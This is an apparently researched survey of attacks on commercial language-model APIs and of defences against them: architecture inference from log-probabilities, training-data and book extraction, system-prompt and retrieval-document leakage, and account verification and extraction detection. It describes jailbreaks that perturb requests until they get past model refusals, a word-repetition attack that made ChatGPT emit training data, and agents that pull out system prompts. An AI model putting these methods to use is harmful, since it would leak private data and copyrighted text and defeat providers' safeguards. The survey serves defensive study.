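*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents NightVision, an attack on APIs that return only the log-probability of the token they picked and accept no logit bias. NightVision prompts the model with strange strings of characters, which leave it unsure what comes next, and samples each prompt so many times that a large set of tokens turns up under most of the prompts. Those tokens' log-probabilities fill a table like the one for the espresso shop, and its singular values again suggest the hidden dimension.

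The researchers also timed how long a model takes to start answering. For long prompts, this time is roughly proportional to the product of the number of layers, the hidden dimension and the square of the prompt's length. They measured the constants on models whose design they knew, then solved for the number of layers and used it to estimate the parameter count.

On 32 open models, NightVision's estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, its estimates of the number of layers and total size were off by about 53%, even when the researchers supplied the true hidden dimension. A typical run took about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative $1 per million. Estimating the hidden dimension to within 30% took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack. The researchers ran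 the models themselves, so they have not shown that the timing measurements work on a commercial service with changing traffic and unknown hardware.

A rough size estimate is not worth that price to a competitor. Ellis and colleagues also mention a method that needs only the model's text output, so no limit on log-probabilities would stop it. It involves asking a model obscure factual questions and estimating its size from how many it gets right, because larger models can memorise more.

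### Signatures in the numbers

The space containing a model's scores reveals its hidden dimension and also identifies the model. Two models' scores almost never lie in the same space, even when one is a slightly later version of the other. In 2024 Finlayson and colleagues took a full set of scores from one saved version of Pythia, a small open model, and matched it to that version and to none of the neighbouring versions. Customers could use such a test to detect unannounced changes to a model. If the scores change but the space stays the same, the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

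A simpler check for model changes needs only the top few log-probabilities for one token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) proposes sending the same short prompt at different times and comparing these values, since most changes to a model affect nearly all its weights. The comparison must allow for small random differences in the results of identical requests. The same check could have exposed the resellers that sold a small open model as GPT-5, but only if both they and OpenAI had returned log-probabilities on requests for GPT-5.

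Attackers can fake a signature based only on the space, because they can learn the space from about d sets of scores. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a signature that is harder to fake. Most language models rescale their hidden vectors to a standard length before the last layer. In the toy model, the hidden vectors would all lie on a circle, and the last layer would stretch the circle into an ellipse. In a real model, the ellipse has thousands of dimensions, and every set of scores lies on it.

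The researchers tested this on four open models. They faked the simpler signature by altering each model's scores to fit the others' spaces, and the ellipse still identified the true source by several orders of magnitude. To fake the ellipse, an attacker would have to calculate it from about d(d + 3)/2 sets of scores, where d is the model's hidden dimension, or 8.4 million sets when d is 4,096. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the data would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters priced like GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers roughly extrapolate that their program would take thousands of years to calculate the ellipse for that largest model. They completed the calculation for a model with a hidden dimension of 64.

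They suggest that a provider could give its ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check the answer's log-probabilities against the ellipse. A forger could still combine genuine sets of log-probabilities from different answers, so the third party would also have to check that each set fits the text before it.

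Unlike a deliberate watermark, this signature needs no work from the provider. But it is in the log-probabilities, so nobody can use it to trace an essay or a chatbot's reply to a model from the text alone.

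## Extracting training data, system prompts and private documents

Outsiders can also get readable text out of a model, such as a passage it memorised in training, the developer's system prompt, or a document that software fetched to help it answer a question. These need different defences because memorised passages are in the model's parameters, while system prompts and fetched documents are in its input.

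### Why a model repeats its training text

During training, a developer adjusts the parameters to make each next token of the training text more probable. Most of what a model learns is general, such as which words tend to follow "the coffee is". But if a passage appears often enough in the training text, the model can learn exactly how that passage continues. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) loosely defines memorisation as a model assigning unusually high probability to particular training sequences.

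The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly with length unless the model is nearly certain of each token. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 99%, the model will write the passage about 61% of the time. At 50% each, the chance is about one in a quadrillion. A long match between a model's output and a web page is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, provided the prompt did not contain the text.

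Researchers usually count a model's output as extracted training data only if at least 50 tokens in a row, about 37 words, match the training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, looked for chance overlaps between a large training dataset and news articles written after it. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe.

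*The Files are in the Computer* (Grimmelmann, 2024) distinguishes memorisation, which happens in training, from extraction, in which a user deliberately gets a near-exact copy out, and regurgitation, in which the model produces such a copy whatever the user intended. A model can therefore have memorised a passage that none of its users has seen, and one attempt to extract it may fail. If the model gives a different word a slightly higher probability at one point, software that always picks the most likely token will never produce the passage, but repeated sampling may.

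### What the early attacks recovered

According to Rijo's *Explaining regurgitation* (2026), Nicholas Carlini and eleven co-authors gave the first practical demonstration of training data extraction in 2021. They selected 1,800 candidate passages from the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and confirmed that more than 600 were verbatim training text. Some contained people's contact details. The 600 passages made up only about 0.00001% of the training data. Because the researchers had to check candidates by hand with web searches, nobody could tell whether GPT-2 had memorised very little or the checking had missed most of what it had memorised.

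Nasr and colleagues tested the earlier attack on nine open models whose training data is public. They prompted each model with short random snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and used software to search the training data for matches of 50 tokens. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output was memorised text. They recovered between 365,000 and 2.9 million different sequences per model, so the attack had worked much better than its inventors could verify. Even these counts were too low, since one model with 6 billion parameters yielded about 590,000 sequences in the first billion tokens and more than 30 million when the researchers generated 500 times as much text.

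ChatGPT at first seemed about 50 times less likely to leak training data than any earlier model, because its chat training had taught it to answer questions rather than continue text. Nasr and colleagues found that asking it to repeat one word endlessly made it stop responding like an assistant and write ordinary internet text, which contained training data 150 times as often as its normal responses. They recovered more than 10,000 training examples for about $200, showing that chat training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. The attack worked only on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before they published.

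Larger models generally memorise more. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the memorised share of the output was 0.77% for a RedPajama model with 3 billion parameters and 1.44% for one with 7 billion. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compared two OLMo 3 models of different sizes with the same training data and found up to 50% less memorised code in the smaller one. The study excluded code that a separate reference model also reproduced, which removes standard phrases any programmer might write.

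### Whole books from production models

Averages can hide large differences between texts. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested models with public weights on 200 books. They found that a few models had memorised entire books, while the results for others varied greatly.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak, repeating the request with random changes to spelling and word order until one version got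 past the refusal.

The researchers measured the share of the book that came back nearly word for word and in order, counting only blocks of at least 100 words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest block, in words | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
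| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none needed | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none needed | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers also extracted more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most other runs recovered 10% or less, and these were mostly books that the researchers already knew one open model had memorised heavily, so a typical book would probably be harder to extract. Small percentages can still be long passages. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok is about 3,700 words. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models were trained, and none of the four could continue it.

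The scores in the table cannot be used to rank the models, because the settings differed for each. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, but the researchers extracted more text when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals. Its low score therefore reflects refusals at least as much as memorization. The researchers notified all four providers in September 2025, and in December the method still worked on some of the systems. The providers have since released newer models, and these results do not show how much text could be extracted from those.

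*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, after fine-tuning on one author's novels, reproduced up to 85–90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects that figure. The measure counts any run of five matching words, far fewer than the usual 37. The researchers also prompted the models with a detailed plot summary of each excerpt and pooled 100 attempts, so they searched roughly 100 times the book's length for short matches. They ran no control with a book the models could not have seen.

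On the same measure, coverage of Yann Martel's *Life of Pi* rose from 4.9% to 52.5% after fine-tuning a GPT model. But fine-tuning on novels also makes a model write more like a novelist, which would produce more chance matches. Cooper co-wrote the study by Ahmed and colleagues, so has a stake in how researchers measure memorisation, but anyone can check the objections. Cooper accepts that the fine-tuning study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. Researchers had earlier extracted *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. A provider that sells fine-tuning therefore cannot assume that a customer's altered model will still refuse to reproduce memorised text.

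### What ordinary users see

Ordinary conversations rarely contain memorised passages, judging by evidence from the newspapers' lawsuit against OpenAI. Rijo reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation, or 0.00012%. The newspapers' own experts found rates of 0.00011% or lower, and the longest passages were 29 and 43 words. In adversarial tests, the newspapers' experts sent more than 250 million prompts and got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works at issue, averaging less than 4.4% of each work.

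The count of 24 comes from OpenAI's brief, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, so a party to the case chose how to present it. OpenAI had installed a filter to prevent regurgitation of protected books and news articles. In March 2026 a judge ordered it to hand over 88 million logs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Logs from after the filter was installed reflect its effect as well as the model's behavior.

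The low rate is compatible with the results on books, because it measures how often people come across memorised text without trying, while Ahmed and colleagues measured how much a determined person can extract. Deliberate extraction matters more to someone whose phone number is in the training data, because a single success exposes the number.

### Removing duplicates and adding noise

Repetition is one of the strongest causes of memorisation. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites research by Kandpal and colleagues, who found that models regenerate a sequence much more often when it appears many times in the training data. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates before training, which also saves computation.

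The measured benefit is uneven. Nasr and colleagues tested two sizes of Pythia, an open model whose makers trained versions with and without deduplication:

| Pythia model | Memorised share of output | Different sequences recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| 1.4 billion, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| 6.9 billion, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 |

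The deduplicated models did slightly worse. This may be partly because software that removes copies of whole documents can miss a paragraph that many different documents quote. Deduplication probably protects the texts whose copies it removes, but it does not make a model safe overall.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

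Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can change the chance of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. Suppose S is the set of models that would reveal your phone number. If ε is 2 and training without your record has a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a model, training with it has a chance of at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ.

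Developers usually train a model with differential privacy by limiting how far any one example can move the parameters at each step, then adding random noise. The noise hides individual records, but it also hides rare facts that the model ought to learn, and compensating for it takes more computation. Google trained its 1-billion-parameter VaultGemma, released in 2025, this way from the start, with a privacy loss (ε) of at most 2. It found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with 50-token openings from the training data, but judged the model about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier, a loss that companies selling leading models are unlikely to accept.

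The differential privacy guarantee covers one record, which for VaultGemma was a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a phone number appears in a thousand sequences, the guarantee becomes too weak to protect it, so differential privacy works best after the training data has been deduplicated.

### Refusals and output filters

Refusal training and output filters leave the memorised text in the model but are meant to keep it from reaching the user. Both slowed Ahmed and colleagues down without stopping them. GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many jailbreak attempts as Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the Harry Potter book, but it sometimes granted a request it had refused minutes before. Gemini's filter against reciting copyrighted text sometimes returned an empty reply until the researchers changed their settings. Keeping replies short was enough to avoid refusals from Claude. A filter that judges each reply separately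 can miss a book that a user collects over hundreds of replies.

*CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares three defences on an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 model, fine-tuned on five old novels until it had memorised much of them. The first defence trains a small specialist model on the novels and subtracts a multiple of its scores from the main model's scores at every token, which makes the novels' exact wording less likely. The second trains the main model to prefer refusing over copying. The third uses a classifier that examines the model's internal state before it answers and substitutes a refusal if copying looks likely.

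| Defence | Average share of the text copied | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | – |
| Subtracting a specialist's scores | 19.2–20.3% | 0–2% of answers garbled or repetitive |
| Training to refuse | 0.2% | 58% of answers to factual questions fell into loops |
| Classifier before answering | 2.9% | Refused 84% of questions about scenes in the novels |

No defence both stopped the copying and left the model useful. The results depend on the model, since the loops affected only 10–14% of answers on Mistral 7B. The 84% looks worse than it is, because the benchmark counts a close retelling of a scene as a leak, so those questions are supposed to be blocked, though most readers would expect a model to describe how Jonathan Harker meets Dracula. The classifier's false positive rate was 11.3%, far too high for a general assistant.

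A filter that looks only for exact matches also misses paraphrases, which can disclose a private fact just as well. All three defences needed the protected text in advance. That is practical for a list of bestsellers, but a provider seldom knows which of the trillions of words in its training data are private.

### Fine-tuning on private records

Organisations often fine-tune a model on their own records, such as patient notes or support tickets, and give it to staff or customers. *TRAP* (2026) points out that sharing the model instead of the data does not solve the privacy problem, because the parameters contain values memorised from the data.

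How much a model memorises during fine-tuning depends on the fine-tuning method. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that methods that change the model's parameters lead to more memorisation as models grow, while methods that leave the model unchanged and learn only a prompt lead to little memorisation at any size. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, are highly resistant to data extraction even under loose definitions of memorisation.

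The CopyShield experiment shows that this resistance has limits. Alshehyari and colleagues also used a form of LoRA, but trained the model on the five novels 20 times. Given the opening of a passage, the model copied more than half of the next 200 tokens in 45 of 200 tests, and copied all 200 exactly in 36. A firm that trains on each support ticket once or twice runs a much smaller risk, but LoRA does not guarantee privacy.

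*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) trained models on financial documents in seven languages at once and found that extraction rates for personal details differed systematically by language, so an audit in English alone could miss the worst leaks. *TRAP* presents a defence that removes memorised details after fine-tuning. It reports lower worst-case leakage with little loss of usefulness in tests on student essays, job applications and clinical reports, using models of up to 8 billion parameters.

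### System prompts

A model has to read its system prompt to follow it, and it can copy out anything it reads. An instruction to keep the prompt secret is just more text in the input, which the model weighs against the user's request. That explains why most of the custom GPTs that were told to keep their instructions secret revealed them when Wei and Xue simply asked. A few GPTs resisted every single-prompt attack, but longer conversations recovered the instructions of about half of these. Long defensive passages that included examples of requests to refuse were more effective than a plain statement of confidentiality.

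Newer products also leak their system prompts. *Just Ask* (2026) describes an AI agent that extracts them by choosing among questioning techniques, and tests it on five products, including Google's and OpenAI's command-line coding tools. The recovered prompts averaged 0.703 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the originals, compared with 0.606 for the best older method. The score was 0.872 on Google's tool, whose prompt is public. Three of the products are closed, so their scores are harder to verify. A defence designed against the attacks lowered the quality of extraction by only 18.4%.

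Complexity gives system prompts some protection against extraction. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that an existing attack recovered less as prompts became longer and more structured, and less again when the application processed the model's output before showing it. For example, a reply that only fills in three fields on a form leaves little room for a stolen prompt. But these results come from one older attack, and the newer attack in *Just Ask* worked well against real products.

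Developers should therefore follow OWASP's advice to assume that outsiders can read the prompt, and keep secrets out of it. Suppose the espresso firm gives repair shops a discount code. If the system prompt contains the code and an instruction to share it only with repair shops, one successful extraction can make it public, and the firm may not find out. The firm's server already identifies each customer at login, so it can check whether that customer is a repair shop and apply the discount itself, without ever sending the code to the model.

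A leaked system prompt can do harm even if it contains no secrets. The prompts that *Just Ask* recovered contained rules against jailbreaks and descriptions of what the products' filters cover, which could help someone plan another attack. Rivals can also copy a leaked prompt. Wei and Xue found 119 pairs of GPTs with nearly the same instructions, including two pairs whose instructions were identical but whose creators were different, though this does not show who copied whom.

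### Documents fetched for an answer

Many companies let an assistant answer from their own files through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAGLeak* (2026) lists its three parts: a knowledge base of documents, a retriever that picks those relevant to a question, and a generator, the model that writes the answer. The retriever usually represents each document and each question as a list of numbers, and picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. The software then adds those documents to the model's input.

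The attacker needs a question that makes the retriever fetch something sensitive and makes the model repeat it. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried this on 25 custom GPTs with uploaded files, and all 25 leaked text within two queries. With 100 queries, they recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book (roughly 32,000 words) and 3% of a collection of about 1.6 million words (roughly 47,000 words). The yield therefore depended much more on the number of queries than on the size of the collection.

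*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes defences that reject suspicious requests before retrieval. These can catch a crude demand to print everything, but they are weaker against an employee who asks what the managing director earns. The wording of that question does not show whether it comes from a payroll clerk, who has a legitimate reason to ask, or an apprentice, who does not.

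### Checking permissions before retrieval

A firm can try to handle this by telling the model who is asking and instructing it to discuss salaries only with payroll staff, while keeping all its files in one knowledge base. When the apprentice asks, the retriever fetches the salary list because it is the closest match. The list is now in the model's input, and its protection depends entirely on the model following the instruction. The results for system prompts suggest that this protection is weak.

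The safer design gives the retriever the user's identity. Before searching, the retriever excludes every document the user could not open directly, using the file store's access list. The salary list never reaches the model, so no prompt can extract it. The software must take the identity from the login, not the conversation, or the apprentice could claim to be the payroll clerk. Checking permissions after the search but before the model reads anything also keeps the contents secret, though it can leave too few documents to answer from.

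*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) offers some evidence for enforcing access outside the model. It describes a system that encrypts private documents and isolates them from public ones, and it reports a 0% success rate for every attack tested, including prompt injection. The paper did not test permissions for individual users, but the same reasoning applies to them. The attacks included rebuilding documents from the lists of numbers used for searching, so a firm should protect the search index as carefully as the files.

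Permission checks also limit the damage from a tampered component, the danger that *RAGLeak* studies. A model with a hidden backdoor can reveal only the documents that the retriever passes to it. Fine-tuning offers no equivalent protection, because everyone who uses the model queries the same parameters. A firm that wants different staff to see different records, such as salaries, should therefore keep them in a document store and not train on them.

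Permission checks do not stop the prompt injections described earlier from using a connected application to send out documents the user is allowed to read. They also do not help when the permissions are too broad. Many firms have confidential spreadsheets in folders that all staff can open, and these have stayed private only because nobody knew where to look. An assistant that searches every folder can find them and quote them to any employee who asks, so a firm should review its file permissions before connecting an assistant.

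## Verifying API customers, limiting use and detecting extraction

A firm that connects an assistant to its files knows who its employees are, but a model provider often knows an API customer only by an email address, a phone number and a payment card. Providers therefore check who opens an account, cap each account's use, and search their traffic for signs that someone is copying the model.

### Terms, regions and identity checks

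A rule in the terms of use against training competing models on a provider's answers doesn't physically stop anyone, but mainly gives the provider grounds to close an account. The terms also set out who may be a customer. OpenAI and Google publish lists of the countries where they offer their APIs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*, Anthropic went further in September 2025 and cut off any company majority-owned or controlled by Chinese entities, wherever it is based, at an expected cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Ownership is harder to check than location, since a company can hide behind a shell company, as MiniMax did. Anthropic did not explain how it would apply the rule to cloud resellers.

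OpenAI requires a phone number to create a customer's first API key but not later ones, according to its page *What does phone verification look like?*. It may require further verification for some models and features. *API Organization Verification* lists business records for companies and, for individuals, an original government ID and possibly a selfie. OpenAI doesn't accept scans, screenshots or digital ID cards, and each person can verify only one account or organisation.

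That last rule is probably the most effective against a large campaign, because the campaign's cost grows with the number of accounts. A copier who wants 3,500 verified accounts has to find 3,500 people. Lawfare reported that agents do recruit people for this, but a recruit costs more than a new email address. However, customers who fail the check keep whatever access they already had, and a thief with a verified company's API key can avoid it.

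Copiers also look for the accounts that are easiest to get. Anthropic found that they most often exploited its routes for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and has tightened verification for all three. The students and small companies those routes were meant for now face stricter checks too.

### Rate limits, spending limits and tiers

A rate limit caps how much a customer can use per minute, and a spending limit caps the monthly bill. The big providers raise both limits as a customer builds up a history. The table draws on Anthropic's *Rate limits*, Google's *Billing* and OpenAI's *Rate limits*. The figures for OpenAI's upper tiers come from *OpenAI API rate limits*, a summary by the software vendor Respan.

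| Provider | Tier | How a customer qualifies | Monthly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Free | Is in a supported country | $100 |
| OpenAI | Build | Has bought $5 of credit | $500 |
| OpenAI | Launch | Has bought $100 of credit | $5,000 |
| OpenAI | Grow | Has bought $500 of credit | $200,000 |
| Anthropic | Evaluation | New, or little history | Below the Start tier |
| Anthropic | Start | Automatic, from history and standing | $500 |
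| Anthropic | Build | Same | $1,000 |
| Anthropic | Scale | Same | $200,000 |
| Google | Tier 1 | Has linked a billing account | $250 |
| Google | Tier 2 | Has paid $100, and 3 days have passed | $2,000 |
| Google | Tier 3 | Has paid $1,000, and 30 days have passed | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

The limits apply to a whole organisation or project, so a customer can't get round them by creating extra keys. Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. A Start customer can get up to 100,000 output tokens a minute from the Fable 5 models. Google's *Rate limits* also lists a spending limit for every ten minutes, from $10 in Tier 1 to $200 in Tier 3. OpenAI also limits how fast traffic can grow. As a rule of thumb, a customer already sending a million input tokens a minute should increase its traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes.

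How much these limits would slow a copier depends on the account's tier. The fine-tuning dataset priced earlier had 20 billion tokens and cost $300,000 at an illustrative $15 per million. A Start account at Anthropic would reach its $500 monthly cap after about 33 million tokens, which takes less than six hours at full speed, so a copier would need 600 such accounts to finish in a month. A single Scale account could generate the dataset in 17 days at 800,000 output tokens a minute, plus a pause at the $200,000 cap until the next month began.

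The tiers do little to stop anyone with money. At OpenAI, $500 of credit is enough to raise the monthly limit to $200,000. Anthropic says that its lower starting limits for new customers are meant to prevent fraud, and that its standard limits are meant to prevent accidental overspending and share capacity fairly. Google's 30-day wait is better suited to stopping copiers, because customers cannot pay to shorten it and it gives the company a month to watch the account. A copier can still buy or steal an account that is already old enough.

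### Thousands of quiet accounts

Limits on each account do little against a campaign that uses thousands of accounts. Even Alibaba's reported peak averaged only about 860 exchanges per account per day, or one every 100 seconds, while Anthropic's Start tier now allows 1,000 to 4,000 requests a minute, depending on the model. Moonshot's relay made fewer than six requests per account per day.

Providers would have to lower the limits very far to catch traffic like this, and doing so would restrict honest customers first. A company that processes insurance claims may easily send a thousand requests in an hour. The limits still help indirectly, because they force anyone copying a model on a large scale to open many accounts, and accounts run by one operator tend to resemble each other, which can help providers detect them.

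Anthropic noticed similarities between accounts in DeepSeek's traffic. The accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated their timing, as if software were spreading the load between them. Anthropic also published a prompt similar to ones it had seen, telling the model to act as an expert data analyst and give insights backed by complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but Anthropic describes variations arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

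NSA, CISA and FBI add signals based on volume. They advise companies to look for usage out of proportion to the subscription, new accounts that go straight to their maximum, and throughput on the scale of a large enterprise. All these signals have innocent explanations too:

| Signal | Why a copier produces it | Who else might |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical prompts from many accounts | One script writes them all | Developers who installed the same open-source agent |
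| Shared payment card or network address | One operator runs the accounts | An agency paying for its clients; a university |
| Traffic that rises and falls together | Software balances the load | Companies that schedule jobs for midnight |
| Heavy use of a cheap subscription | A team or a script shares it | One developer who leaves agents running overnight |
| Maximum use from the first day | There is no product to build first | A company moving over from a rival provider |

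A provider that has identified one part of a campaign can use these links to find the rest. In July, for example, OpenAI followed related prompts to a larger cluster of users. The company also tightened its signup controls and extended its monitoring to linked networks, according to The Tribune.

### Comparing a window of requests with normal traffic

Researchers have tried to detect extraction from the text of requests alone. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) judge requests in batches of 1,500 because individual extraction requests often look ordinary. To use their method, a provider needs a store of normal past requests but no examples of attacks.

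A small program first turns each request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that requests with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then compares the new window with a sample of normal requests by a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the sample + average similarity within the window − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the window is normal, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If a copier keeps asking about medicine, similarity might average 0.5 within the window, compared with 0.3 within the sample and 0.2 between the two. The result is then 0.3 + 0.5 − (2 × 0.2) = 0.4. To set the threshold for a high result, the researchers compared normal samples with each other 1,000 times and chose the level that 95% of the results stayed below.

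The study compared the new detector with six older ones on 14 pairings of normal and extraction requests, with the extraction requests drawn from four published methods. These are the shares of windows flagged by the new detector and two of the others. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far each request lies from the centre of normal traffic, and PRADA was designed for image models.

| Extraction requests in the window | MMD | Mahalanobis | PRADA |
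|---|---|---|---|
| None (false positives) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

The false positive rate is well below the 5% expected from the threshold, probably because the detector averages each window's score over 20 normal samples, which reduces random variation.

Extraction is harder to detect when it is mixed with normal traffic. When extraction requests make up a share ρ of the window, the expected score falls to ρ² of its full value, so at 5% it is 1/400 of that value. A larger window reduces the random noise in the score. On five of the pairings, the detector caught 93.6% of windows with 10% extraction when each window held 1,500 requests, but only 4.8% when each held 100. An account that sends six requests a day would need 250 days to fill a window of 1,500, so the provider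 has to pool accounts. If it pools the wrong ones, normal traffic hides the signal. Information about which accounts are linked is therefore valuable even when the detector reads only text.

A copier who knows about the detector can choose requests that look more ordinary. When Liu and colleagues tested this in an attack on a film-review classifier, detection at 5% dilution fell from 84% to 70%. The disguise also reduced the copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%. They tried only two disguises, on one task, and a copier with more time might find one that reduces accuracy less.

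Contaminated reference data did more damage. When 5% of the supposedly normal sample came from someone copying the model, the detector flagged 63% of the windows of honest traffic and almost none of those with 5% extraction. A provider that builds its sample from last month's traffic can't be sure that it contains no extraction queries.

The 0.3% false positive rate probably also understates how often the detector would flag honest customers in practice. In these tests, the honest windows came from the same collection as the normal sample, so film reviews, for example, were compared with other film reviews. Real customers vary far more. A firm that sends only Portuguese shipping contracts would look very different from the provider's average traffic even though it had done nothing wrong.

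### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a provider receives a billion requests, and one in 10,000 is part of an extraction campaign. Its detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate requests. All these figures are assumptions, although 0.1% is the ceiling Anthropic quotes for its reasoning-extraction classifiers.

If 100,000 of a billion requests are extraction attempts, a detector that flags 99% of those and 0.1% of legitimate requests will produce 99,000 correct flags and about a million false ones. Only 9% of its flags will be right. A provider that banned every customer with a flagged request would mostly ban innocent customers, and the heaviest users would tend to be banned first. A customer who sends 10,000 legitimate requests can expect about ten false flags and is almost certain to have at least one.

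The 9% depends heavily on how rare extraction is. If the provider runs the same detector only on a group of accounts where one request in 100 is extraction, 91% of the flags are right. New accounts at maximum use might be such a group. Extraction may also make up more than one in 10,000 of all requests at times. Alibaba's peak of 3 million exchanges a day would be that small a share only if Anthropic handled about 30 billion exchanges a day.

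Checking requests in windows has the same problem. A billion requests make about 667,000 windows of 1,500. At a false positive rate of 0.3%, about 2,000 honest windows would raise an alarm, while the 100,000 extraction requests would fill only about 67 windows if the copier mixed in no other requests. Only 3% of the alarms would be correct. A team could still investigate 2,000 alarms, but not a million.

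A second signal, even a mediocre one, can greatly improve detection. Suppose it fires on 80% of extraction requests and 5% of legitimate ones, and the provider acts only when both signals fire. The improvement depends on whether the two signals are wrong about the same customers.

| Rule | Extraction requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
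| Detector alone | 99,000 | about 1,000,000 | 9% |
| Both, errors independent | 79,200 | about 50,000 | 61% |
| Both, second signal fires on half of the detector's false alarms | 79,200 | about 500,000 | 14% |

The last row is often closer to reality. A company testing a new product may send many similar prompts at machine speed from a new account, setting off three alarms just because its tests are automated. The provider would then count one piece of evidence as three. Signals from different sources provide stronger evidence when combined. For example, repetitive prompts and a payment card that also appears on 40 other accounts are less likely to occur together by chance.

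### Bans and charges for blocked requests

Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over unauthorised distillation, and that the pace rose significantly over the summer. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours of the start of a campaign. Even within two hours, a campaign running at Alibaba's peak rate would collect about 250,000 exchanges.

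The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of success, because copiers replace accounts and a rising count could mean better detection or more copying. Anthropic's lost sales are better evidence that it is serious. The company reports turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A trillion tokens would be worth up to $15 million at the illustrative price used above, though most of this traffic was probably input, which is cheaper.

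Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some requests that it blocks before the model answers. The Tribune lists this alongside bans and usage caps as a way to restrain persistent abusers. Without the charge, a copier who gets through once in 100 attempts would pay for only that one request. If each blocked request costs two cents, a success costs about $2 more, and 10,000 successes about $20,000 more. This deters only copiers who pay their own bills, because charges on a stolen key go to its owner.

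Clubic objects that legitimate customers also pay when the filter blocks their requests by mistake. Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests only where it estimates the error rate at below 0.1%. A customer who sends a million requests might pay for up to 1,000 that were wrongly blocked, or $20 at two cents each. The sum is trivial, but it is awkward that the provider earns money when its filter is wrong. Refunding customers for innocent requests that were blocked would cost little and answer most of the objection.

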